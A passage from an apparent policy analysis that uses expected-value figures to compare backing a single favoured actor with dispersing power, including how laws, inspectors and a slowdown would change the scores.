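With these figures, neither change by itself reverses the ranking. If domination is almost certain anyway, distrust of the favoured actor lowers both scores but gives little reason to prefer dispersal, because dispersal would usually end with a winner who counts as 0. If backing the favoured actor makes domination more likely, backing is still better if that actor is more than about 63 percent likely to stay trustworthy. Dispersal's win in the last row also depends on a world without a dominant power being fairly good, with v above about 0.48.

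Limits on the leader would change several of these numbers. Starting from the last row, suppose that laws, inspectors and a modest slowdown raise the chance that the favoured actor stays trustworthy from 50 to 70 percent and cut the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 10 percent, but also lower the favoured actor's chance of dominating from 70 to 60 percent. Backing a limited leader then scores 0.43, more than either strategy in that row. It would still beat dispersal unless the favoured actor's chance of dominating fell below about 53 percent. But a country that chose dispersal could pass the same laws at home, and if they made the favoured actor just as trustworthy, dispersal would score 0.42.
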